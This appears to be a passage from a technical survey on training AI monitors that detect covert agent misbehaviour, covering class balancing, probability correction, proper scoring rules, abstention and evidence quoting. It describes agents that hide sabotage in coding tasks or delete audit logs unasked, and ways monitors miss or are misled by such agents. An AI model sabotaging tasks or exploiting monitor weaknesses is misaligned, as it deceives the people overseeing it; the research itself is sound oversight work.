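| Model | Unsafe cases caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% → 95.5% | 24.6% → 12.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 98.8% | 3.7% → 12.8% |
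| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3% → 98.4% | 16.9% → 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% → 98.4% | 15.4% → 40.1% |

The comparison tests the whole reward and extra training on hard cases together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. But it shows that the same penalties can suit one model and make another flag 40% of safe prescriptions. The data were also close to balanced, with 53% of prescriptions unsafe, so the experiment didn't test whether a penalty stops a monitor from always giving the common verdict when unsafe prescriptions are rare.

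Tobacco risk, one of the rare risk categories, applied to 1.2% of the training cases. After the reinforcement learning, its F1 score fell from 33.3 to 0 for Qwen3-14B and from 16.7 to 0 for Qwen3-8B. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the penalty for wrongly marked categories suppresses rare ones. That would be base-rate collapse within a single category, but the test set had only eight tobacco cases, so the scores are only a hint of it.

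### Dropping groups without a signal

A developer can also discard groups whose rewards are all the same and fill the batch with others. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, combined this filtering with class balancing and tested what each adds. They trained Qwen3-4B to write reasoning and a label for long documents, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The three tasks were deciding whether a contract supports a statement (ContractNLI), predicting from reviews whether the ICLR conference accepted a paper, and predicting from hospital notes whether a patient would be readmitted (MIMIC). At the start of reinforcement learning, only 19% to 29% of groups contained both right and wrong answers.

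Their method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO, builds each batch of 16 documents as follows:

1. Give each class an equal quota, for example eight documents per class when there are two.
2. Draw about six times as many candidates from each class as its quota requires.
3. Sample eight rollouts for each candidate.
4. Discard the candidates whose eight rewards are identical.
5. Keep the first survivors in each class up to its quota. If too few survive, fill the gap with random documents from the same class.

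The researchers compared this version with one that drew candidates without regard to class and another that balanced the classes but discarded nothing. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Training | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Balanced Dynamic GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Without class balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
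| Without discarding groups | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

Without class balancing, the readmission model nearly collapsed into always predicting no readmission. It predicted readmission for 6% of patients when the true rate was 22%, and it scored lower than before reinforcement learning. Yet one measure of how well the sentences in its explanations matched the evidence in the patient's record rose from 0.057 to 0.080. The researchers attribute this rise to the mostly negative predictions, which are easier to support. A monitor that always answers "benign" could likewise write rationales that score well.

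Rarity alone does not explain the collapse. The rarest contract label made up only 11% of the data, yet the contract model did slightly better without balancing, probably because its classes were easier to tell apart. It already scored 0.817 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.620 for the readmission model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the table may be noise. A monitor for covert misbehaviour is probably more like the readmission model, because the task is hard and the base rate is even lower.

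Discarding groups also saved time. Balanced Dynamic GRPO reached its best score three to five times faster than the version that kept every group. On four H100 GPUs, its full training took 1.6 to 3.9 hours, compared with 6.4 to 7.7 hours for the other version. The slower version ran for three times as many steps because many of its groups gave no update, and it also used a slightly different limit on update size.

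The researchers did not test filtering before balancing, but at a 2% base rate that order would leave few misbehaving documents to balance, since only about two of 96 candidates drawn without regard to class would contain misbehaviour. Drawing 48 from each class gives the filter enough to choose from, as long as the monitor still flags some misbehaviour. If each rollout has a 10% chance of flagging it, about 27 of the 48 misbehaving candidates pass the filter. At 1%, fewer than four pass, and the random documents that fill the quota mostly give no update. Balancing therefore works best from the first step of training, because it is much less effective once the monitor has almost stopped flagging misbehaviour.

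### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A monitor trained on balanced data learns that half of all transcripts contain misbehaviour. If it states probabilities, they will be far too high in use. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds of misbehaviour given the transcript = strength of the evidence × odds before reading it

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely this transcript is among misbehaving sessions than among benign ones. Balancing leaves it unchanged and alters only the odds before reading, which are 1 to 1 in training and 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, in use. The developer therefore divides the monitor's stated odds by 49. In logarithms, with logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the general rule is:

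logit(*p* in use) = logit(*p* stated) + logit(base rate in use) − logit(base rate in training)

A stated probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 49 gives odds of 9/49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 0.155. In log-odds, the same calculation is 2.197 − 3.892 − 0 = −1.695, which also converts to 0.155.

| Stated probability after balanced training | Probability at a 2% base rate |
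|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 |

The correction preserves the ranking of the transcripts, so the AUROC stays the same. It also applies to a monitor trained with class weights, which have the same effect as balanced sampling. The corrected probability depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If the base rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, a stated probability of 0.90 becomes 0.043.

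The rule also assumes that the monitor's probabilities were accurate on balanced data, and that the transcripts within each class are similar in training and in use. Adding hundreds of benign "clean up" transcripts breaks the second assumption, because the phrase is less common in benign sessions in use. Discarding the easy groups also breaks it, because the remaining transcripts are harder overall than those the monitor will be used on. A developer who does either should check the corrected probabilities on labelled transcripts from real use.

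### Signs of collapse in the training logs

Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign because it can rise during a collapse. The table follows a hypothetical monitor trained on data with a 2% base rate, with eight rollouts per transcript. It assumes that all transcripts in a class are equally likely to be flagged.

| Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
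| True-positive rate | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of all verdicts that are flags | 6.5% | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| Groups with identical rewards | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| Misbehaving groups with all eight verdicts wrong | 0% | 2% | 85% |

The flag rate is the easiest measure to log because it needs no labels. In a balanced batch it should stay near 50%, and a steady move towards 0% or 100% is a reason to stop the run. The rate can mislead on unbalanced data, as in the middle column, where it is 1.8%, close to the true base rate of 2%, although the monitor misses 60% of the misbehaviour.

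To detect this, the developer needs the monitor's accuracy on each class. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests monitors that look for errors in written reasoning. One monitor flagged 94.5% of all examples. It caught 97.2% of the faulty ones, so it would rank first by that figure alone. But it passed only 7.8% of the sound examples, and its AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than guessing.

Measuring the true-positive rate also requires enough misbehaving transcripts. A validation set of 1,000 transcripts at a 2% base rate contains only 20, so a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. With 200 misbehaving transcripts, the standard error falls to about 3 points. If the monitor outputs scores, the developer can also log the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) recommends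 when false alarms are a serious problem. A fall in this measure means that the monitor is getting worse at separating the classes, whereas a fall in only the ordinary true-positive rate may just mean that it flags fewer transcripts.

The share of groups with identical rewards doesn't by itself show whether the monitor has collapsed, because it approaches 100% both when the monitor always gives the same verdict and when it is always right. The developer should log the share separately for each class and split it into groups with all verdicts right and groups with all verdicts wrong. If a growing share of the misbehaving groups are all wrong while the benign groups are all right, the monitor is collapsing towards "benign". Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with balanced batches is then likely to work better than training for longer.

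## Rewarding honest probabilities and allowing the monitor to abstain

Correcting a monitor's probabilities for the base rate works only if they are already accurate, and a reward for correct verdicts doesn't train the monitor to make them accurate. A developer can instead score the probability itself. Accurate probabilities also let the monitor abstain on doubtful transcripts and leave them for a person to read. Neither change removes a shortcut, although scoring the probability rewards careful reading in some cases where a right-or-wrong reward doesn't.

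### Proper scoring rules

Suppose many transcripts look alike to the monitor, and 30% of them contain misbehaviour. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy is to answer "benign" every time, which earns 0.7 on average. The best policy would be the same if the share were 1% or 49%. *SanSi* (2026) argues more generally that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability.

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the model reports its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a reported probability *q* by (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for benign. If the true chance of misbehaviour is *p*, the expected penalty is

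*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The monitor can't reduce the first term by changing its report, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. The difference has to be squared because a penalty equal to the absolute difference between *q* and *y* would average 0.3 + 0.4*q* in this example, which is lowest at *q* = 0.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the transcript contains misbehaviour and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't.

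| Reported probability (true chance 0.3) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 |

The Brier and logarithmic penalties differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a monitor reports 0.001 for a transcript labelled "misbehaviour", the Brier penalty is 0.998 and the logarithmic penalty is 6.9. If it reports 0.00001, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 11.5. A steep penalty is useful when misbehaviour is rare and small probabilities matter, but it also gives a few mislabelled transcripts a lot of influence. For this reason, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) add the two penalties together in *Narrow Decision Models* when they train small classifiers to make routine office decisions.

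### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train models that answer questions. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence *q* that the answer is correct. The reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36.

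A model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, even though that is perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct and the model gives it a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The best confidence is therefore *q* = *p*, which leaves *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

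The proof fails for the logarithmic score because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. An honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being correct is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution and could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. On real questions the logarithmic version did not collapse, but its accuracy was 2.6 points lower than the Brier version's.

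A monitor that must choose between two verdicts is less prone to this problem, because both carry the same uncertainty penalty and the more likely one always earns more. The problem returns if the scoring program counts an unreadable verdict as an ordinary wrong answer.

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B. One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. Another model trained on 15,000 maths problems. The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence.

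| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Maths, after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.39 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 72.9%, 0.26 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 72.9%, 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.10 |

RLCR made the stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. However, its calibration error on the six other datasets was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, so a developer can't assume that a monitor's probabilities will stay accurate on a new kind of agent. The separate classifier was also better than RLCR at telling correct maths answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

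The reward for correctness was necessary. When the researchers trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Later results on RLCR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) dispute that RLCR preserves accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence correlates with correctness, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on the AIME 2024 maths contest with RLCR, compared with 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. RLCR also reduced accuracy on all three of their programming benchmarks.

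The AIME result overstates the loss on maths. The contest has only 30 problems, and RLCR beat the same GRPO baseline on three of the other four maths benchmarks. Over all five, RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO 57.4%. A version of GRPO that didn't have to state its confidence in words reached 60.4%, so part of the loss may come from asking for a confidence.

The RLCR formula suggests why accuracy could suffer most on hard problems. With honest confidence, the expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore adds only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. This doesn't happen with a two-way verdict. The likelier verdict has an expected reward of *p*² and the other has (1 − *p*)², so the difference is 2*p* − 1, the same as under a right-or-wrong reward.

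Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, rewards the answer and the confidence separately and applies each reward only to its own part of the text. It averaged 60.8% accuracy on maths with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. But its confidence penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a mix of the answer's own correctness and the whole group's success rate. If all of a monitor's rollouts rely on the phrase "clean up", both values are 1 on the 90% of transcripts where the phrase gives the right answer and 0 on the rest. The monitor then gets the lowest average penalty by stating a confidence of 1, not 0.9.

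Other work finds limits in the confidences that models report. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR and three similar methods still gave mostly high confidences on maths problems and remained overconfident overall. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful loss of accuracy from RLCR in a 30-billion-parameter model, but every confidence they observed had a single decimal place. A monitor with this limit could not report a probability between 0 and 0.1, where most transcripts belong when the base rate is 2%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence that the model expresses about its reasoning.

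### Scoring a probability of misbehaviour

RLCR scores confidence in an answer. A monitor can simply report the probability of misbehaviour, and the reward then needs only one term:

*R* = −(*q* − *y*)²

If the monitor reports a 0.3 probability of misbehaviour, it receives a reward of −0.49 when the transcript contains misbehaviour and −0.09 when it is benign. The monitor reports only the probability, which the developer later turns into a verdict, so it has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose.

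*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events. An output without a readable probability earned −1 in one version and −0.25 in another. A forecast of 0.5 also always earns −0.25, so an unreadable answer never scores higher on average than an honest forecast.

Even with a proper score, standard GRPO can favour dishonest probabilities because it divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 70% of similar-looking transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the monitor's two rollouts report 0.7 and 0.9. The report of 0.9 scores better by 0.08 on a misbehaving transcript, while 0.7 scores better by 0.32 on a benign one. The honest report of 0.7 therefore scores higher on average, since 0.3 × 0.32 is more than 0.7 × 0.08. After the division, however, the better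 rollout always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so training favours 0.9, which scores better on 70% of the transcripts.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this overconfidence with a logarithmic reward when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 hardly differed (67% and 68%). RLCR's training also left out the division.

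A developer with labelled transcripts may not need reinforcement learning to train the monitor's probabilities. Antunes and colleagues point out that when the label is known, a model can learn directly from a proper score, without the noise that sampling adds. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a Brier penalty on the words that state their confidence. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in *SanSi*'s own comparison, with a lower ECE in all three pairs of runs and about the same accuracy. Its clearer advantage for a monitor is that it also trains the rationale.

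### When abstaining pays

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining *a*. If a monitor has confidence *c* in its more likely verdict, its expected score for answering is *c*, so it should answer only when *c* is greater than *a*. With *a* = 0.8, it flags a transcript when the probability of misbehaviour is above 0.8, passes it when that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

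Misses usually cost more than false alarms, so the two limits should differ. Let a miss cost *M*, a false alarm *F* and an abstention *A*, and let *p* be the probability of misbehaviour. Passing the transcript costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The monitor should therefore

- pass the transcript if *p* < *A*/*M*;
- flag it if *p* > 1 − *A*/*F*;
- abstain in between.

If the penalty is *M* = 20 for a miss, *F* = 1 for a false alarm and *A* = 0.5 for abstaining and sending the transcript to a person, the monitor should pass transcripts whose probability of misbehavior is below 0.025, flag those above 0.5 and abstain on the rest. If *A* is more than *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which is about 0.95 here, abstaining is never worthwhile.

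A developer can apply these limits to a monitor that reports probabilities, and can change them later without retraining. Alternatively, the developer can make abstaining one of the monitor's possible answers and reward it during training.

### Models that abstain too much or too little

Many experiments give +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the questions are. That can suit open questions, where a model's best answer may have only a 10% chance of being correct. But when there are only two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so a monitor trained with this reward would never learn to abstain. The penalty for a wrong verdict has to be larger. With a penalty of λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so a threshold of 80% needs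 a penalty of 4.

Training can also lead a model to abstain on nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) found this "abstention trap" when training on factual questions with the +1/0/−1 reward. Early on, most of the groups of rollouts that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always got the positive advantage in those groups. Once every rollout abstained, learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such a collapse mathematically and favours a fix close to RLCR that scores the model on its stated confidence.

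A monitor could also learn to abstain on every transcript if the developer rewards abstention too early. With *a* = 0.8 and an initial accuracy of 60%, always abstaining earns more reward than answering. Waiting until the monitor is right more than 80% of the time would be safer, though none of these experiments tested that on a monitor.

With RLEC, He and colleagues showed that one model can learn several thresholds. The prompt contains a target accuracy *t*, and a wrong answer receives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). An earlier method with the same reward, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced nearly the same abstention rate for every target. The researchers traced this to the division by the standard deviation, which cancelled the size of the penalty in most groups. RLEC omits the division and gradually scales down the rewards for high targets, whose large penalties would otherwise make training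 unstable.

When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter RLEC model increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. It still answered too often, since 81% is well below the 90% target. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts, which the model knew least about.

Learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model accurate probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model with Chow's reward at *a* = 0.5, then had it answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with RLCR. It therefore looks better to train a monitor on probabilities and set the limits for abstaining afterwards, unless the probabilities prove unreliable on real transcripts.

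### A calibrated monitor that follows "clean up"

Suppose a monitor checks only for the phrase in the "clean up" training data, and reports 0.9 when it finds the phrase and 0.1 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, because misbehaviour occurs in 90% of cases with the phrase and 10% of cases without it. Its average Brier penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

In use, 1% of sessions contain misbehaviour whether or not the phrase appears, so the correct probability is 1% in both cases. The base-rate correction instead turns these reports into 8.3% and 0.1%. Abstention doesn't help either. The monitor is 90% confident in every verdict, so it never abstains at *a* = 0.8 and always abstains at *a* = 0.95.

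A proper score can still reward the monitor for using other evidence alongside the phrase. Suppose the monitor can also read the transcript carefully, and this reading is right 80% of the time, whether or not the phrase is misleading. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the monitor gains nothing by using both, because the phrase is the stronger evidence and decides the verdict whenever they disagree. Under the Brier score, the monitor can lower its average penalty from 0.090 to 0.075 by reporting 97% confidence when they agree and 69% when they disagree. With *a* = 0.8, it would then abstain on 260 of the 1,000 training transcripts, including 80 of the 100 on which the phrase is misleading. However, the monitor still relies on the phrase, and the improvement may be too small for training to find this policy.

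A monitor that ignores the transcript can still have zero calibration error. If half the transcripts contain misbehaviour and the monitor always reports 0.5, all its reports fall into one group, and the average report equals the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour. Damani and colleagues saw something similar with a model trained only for correct answers. It reported 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it happened to be right about 90% of the time there.

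Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore compare judges by their Brier and logarithmic scores rather than by ECE. Unlike ECE, the Brier score measures refinement as well as calibration (*Calibeating*, 2022). The calibration part measures how far the reports are from the actual shares, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among transcripts with the same report. A constant guess can be perfectly calibrated, but its refinement part is as bad as possible.

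The table compares four monitors on balanced data, where the phrase is equally common in both classes. The last column gives the Brier penalty.

| Monitor | ECE in training | Brier penalty in training | Brier penalty when the phrase is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Follows only the phrase | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Combines the phrase with careful reading | 0 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
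| Always on the right side, but reports only 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last monitor has the worst calibration error but is by far the most useful. It also has the best Brier score in training, but the phrase-following monitor scores far better there than a constant guess. The phrase-following monitor's failure is visible only on data without the correlation, where it does worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

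## Requiring the monitor to quote its evidence

A monitor can report well-calibrated probabilities and still base its verdicts on the phrase "clean up", because the reward doesn't depend on which part of the transcript the monitor relied on. A developer can change this by requiring the monitor to quote an evidence span, the exact passage that shows the misbehaviour, and rewarding a "misbehaviour" verdict only when the passage passes a check. CoT-Guard's reward includes such a condition. But a weak check accepts the cue itself as evidence, and a monitor that must quote evidence for "misbehaviour" but not for "benign" may stop flagging anything.

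### Four checks on a quoted passage

Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll clean up the workspace first" at step 3 and deletes the audit logs at step 40, although the user never asked for that. The monitor flags the transcript and quotes a passage. From the weakest test to the strongest, the developer can check:

1. whether the quote occurs in the transcript, using a text search;
2. whether it overlaps a passage that annotators marked as evidence;
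3. whether a separate judge model, given only the user's request and the quote, agrees that the quote supports the charge;
4. whether the verdict changes when the developer removes the quote and runs the monitor again.

A monitor that relies on the phrase will probably quote step 3. The quote passes the first check because the sentence appears in the transcript. It fails the second because the annotators marked the command at step 40, and the third because a plan to tidy up doesn't show a covert deletion. It passes the fourth because this monitor stops flagging the transcript once the phrase is removed. The fourth check catches a different monitor, which also relies on the phrase but has learned to quote the deletion.

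| Monitor | Quote occurs | Overlaps the annotation | Judge agrees | Verdict changes on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the phrase and quotes it | yes | no | no | yes |
| Follows the phrase but quotes the deletion | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Finds the deletion and quotes it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The removal test can't replace the second or third check, because it measures only whether the monitor used the passage, not whether the passage is good evidence.

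The overlap check also needs a penalty for long quotes, or a monitor could pass by quoting everything. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the quote that the annotators marked with the share of the marked text that the quote covers. If the marked passage has 100 characters and the monitor quotes 50,000 characters that include it, the quote covers all the evidence but its F1 is 0.4%.

### Real quotes and wrong passages

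Language models often invent quotes, so even the text search is useful. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model with 9 billion parameters on the contract-reading task ContractNLI. Only 59.7% of the passages it cited appeared word for word in the contract.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct verdicts alone, with no example quotes. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and its share of word-for-word quotes rose to 72.9%. The overlap between its quotes and the passages people marked rose from an F1 of 0.493 to 0.564. Part of this last improvement may follow directly from the better verdicts, because a model that wrongly answers "not mentioned" quotes nothing.

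Across different models, though, accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a model quoted its evidence. GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict 80.8% of the time, more often than the untrained model, but both had an overlap score of 0.493.

In a second version, Nayakanti and colleagues trained the model on sampled reasons and quotes. They kept the samples with the right verdict and preferred those whose quotes they could find in the contract. This preference separated the samples in only 21.8% of cases, and the samples tied in 70.6%, usually because all the quotes were copied word for word. Once a model copies accurately, searching for its quotes in the contract can no longer separate good passages from bad ones. The second version reached an accuracy of 79.7% and an overlap of 0.556, but each result comes from a single training run on one dataset.

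### Paying for the right passage

*AgentWatcher*, the 4-billion-parameter monitor for prompt injection, used the overlap check as a reward. When the monitor finds an injected instruction, it has to copy the instruction out. Its reward is:

- on a clean example, 1 for answering "No" and 0 otherwise;
- on an example with an injection, the BLEU score between the copied text and the real instruction, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how many word sequences the two share.

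A correct "Yes" gets no reward if the monitor quotes the wrong passage. The researchers trained on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injection, and compared this reward scheme with the verdict-only one.

The two monitors performed almost equally well. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the protected agent completed 71% of its clean tasks with the overlap-trained monitor and 68% with the other. This test used a random sample of 200 cases, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance. On a set of news articles, one kind of attack succeeded 5% of the time against the overlap-trained monitor and 2% against the other.

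The comparison measured completed tasks and successful attacks, but not how often the copied passages were correct or whether the verdicts depended on them. It therefore provides no evidence that rewarding the monitor for the passage reduces its use of cues.

### Letting a second model judge the passages

In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, a first model reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious excerpts. A second model sees only those excerpts and a description of the agent's task, and gives a suspicion score. This builds the third check into the monitor, because the score must be based on passages that look suspicious by themselves.

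Researchers tested the method with monitors that were prompted but not trained for the task. On BigCodeBench-Sabotage, where an agent hides sabotage in a short coding task, the method with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best ordinary monitor, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the second model raised the gain to 31.5 points. The extra cost was modest because the second model reads little text.

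The researchers tried eight combinations of monitor and test environment, and extract-and-evaluate was the best method in seven. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SHADE-Arena, a set of long personal-assistant tasks, where reading everything worked better.

The researchers' explanation resembles the task misattribution that *CoT-Guard* found in small monitors. Agents often describe their sabotage openly, as if it were part of the job, and a monitor that reads a lot of this starts to treat the sabotage as what the user wanted. The second model is not shown most of the agent's justifications. On SHADE-Arena, however, the first model often accepted them and left out the most suspicious passages.

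The method should also help when a monitor follows cues, because the second model never sees the transcript's length, layout or empty fields and so can't react to them. It could still react to "clean up" if the first model extracts the sentence containing that phrase. The benefit is inferred, since the experiments planted no cues, and it holds only if the second model didn't learn the same shortcut from the same training data.

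### Removing the quoted words

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) applies the removal test to ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that reads single prompts. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and compares the two. It then returns a verdict and quotes the exact unsafe words or phrases. The researchers trained it by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

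Researchers took unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the phrases it had cited, and ran it again. They did this for three versions of ARBITER, each trained on a different dataset and tested on all three datasets. The average probability ARBITER assigned to "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56 when they deleted all the cited phrases.

These drops show that the cited words affect the verdict, but how much is uncertain. Islam and colleagues didn't delete other words of the same length for comparison, so some of each drop may come from damaging the prompt.

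A large drop also doesn't mean that the guardrail judges well. For the version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, deleting all the cited phrases lowered the probability by 0.44 on WildGuardMix test prompts and by 0.73 on AEGIS2.0, another dataset. Yet this version wrongly flagged 6% of the safe prompts in WildGuardMix and 38% in AEGIS2.0. It wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" innocently, and this is some evidence that it doesn't simply react to alarming words.

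A developer who runs this test on an agent monitor should add the missing control, which is to remove a random command of similar length instead of the quoted one. If removing the quoted command changes 70% of the verdicts and removing a random one changes 5%, the quote accounts for about 65 percentage points. The developer should also remove the command's result and any later mention of it, because either could still show that the agent deleted files. Even then, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the monitor ignored its quote. If an agent deletes files in three separate commands and the developer removes only the one quoted, the monitor is right to keep flagging the transcript because of the other two.

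### No passage shows that nothing happened

A monitor can quote one passage to show that the agent deleted the audit logs, but it would have to quote the whole transcript to show that the agent did nothing wrong. If a developer required a quote for "benign" verdicts too, the monitor would learn to attach an irrelevant line. ARBITER avoids this by returning the fixed text "safe prompt" instead of a quote, while *AgentWatcher* and *CoT-Guard* give full reward for a correct "benign" verdict without evidence.

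Requiring a quote for "misbehaviour" verdicts makes it easier to earn reward with a "benign" verdict. In the original "clean up" data, the phrase points to the right verdict on 90% of the transcripts in each class. The table compares average rewards when every correct verdict earns 1 and when a "misbehaviour" verdict must also include a quote that overlaps the deletion.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Quote required |
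|---|---|---|
| Follows the phrase and quotes it | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Always answers "benign" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reads carefully, is right on 80% of each class, quotes the deletion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Follows the phrase, then finds the deletion to quote 80% of the time | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The requirement halves the reward for following the phrase alone, and careful reading now earns much more. But a monitor that follows the phrase and can't yet find the deletion would earn more by never flagging. The monitor in the last row is also a problem, because it still decides by the phrase and earns slightly more than the careful one. A developer would need the removal test to find it.

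In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on a related task, marking the passages of a chatbot's answer that its source documents don't support. The detector shifted towards marking nothing. The reward was the overlap F1, or 1 for an empty list when the answer had no unsupported passages. An empty list is either right or wrong, but a quote can be nearly right and still earn little, because missing by one token on a passage of a few words can lower F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

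Training the detector further with ordinary GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised the precision of the text it marked from 57.5% to 66.4%, but lowered the share of unsupported text it found from 59.9% to 55.1%. The share of faulty summaries in which it marked anything fell more, from 71.1% to 59.8%.

Dong and colleagues largely avoided the loss by adding a larger teacher model during training. When the detector did badly, it received feedback from the teacher that identified weak steps and included a guiding question, but not the answer. The resulting detector had a precision of 67.3% and found 59.8% of the unsupported text. Other differences between the training methods could have contributed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding an empty list.

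### A program checker that learns to answer "correct"

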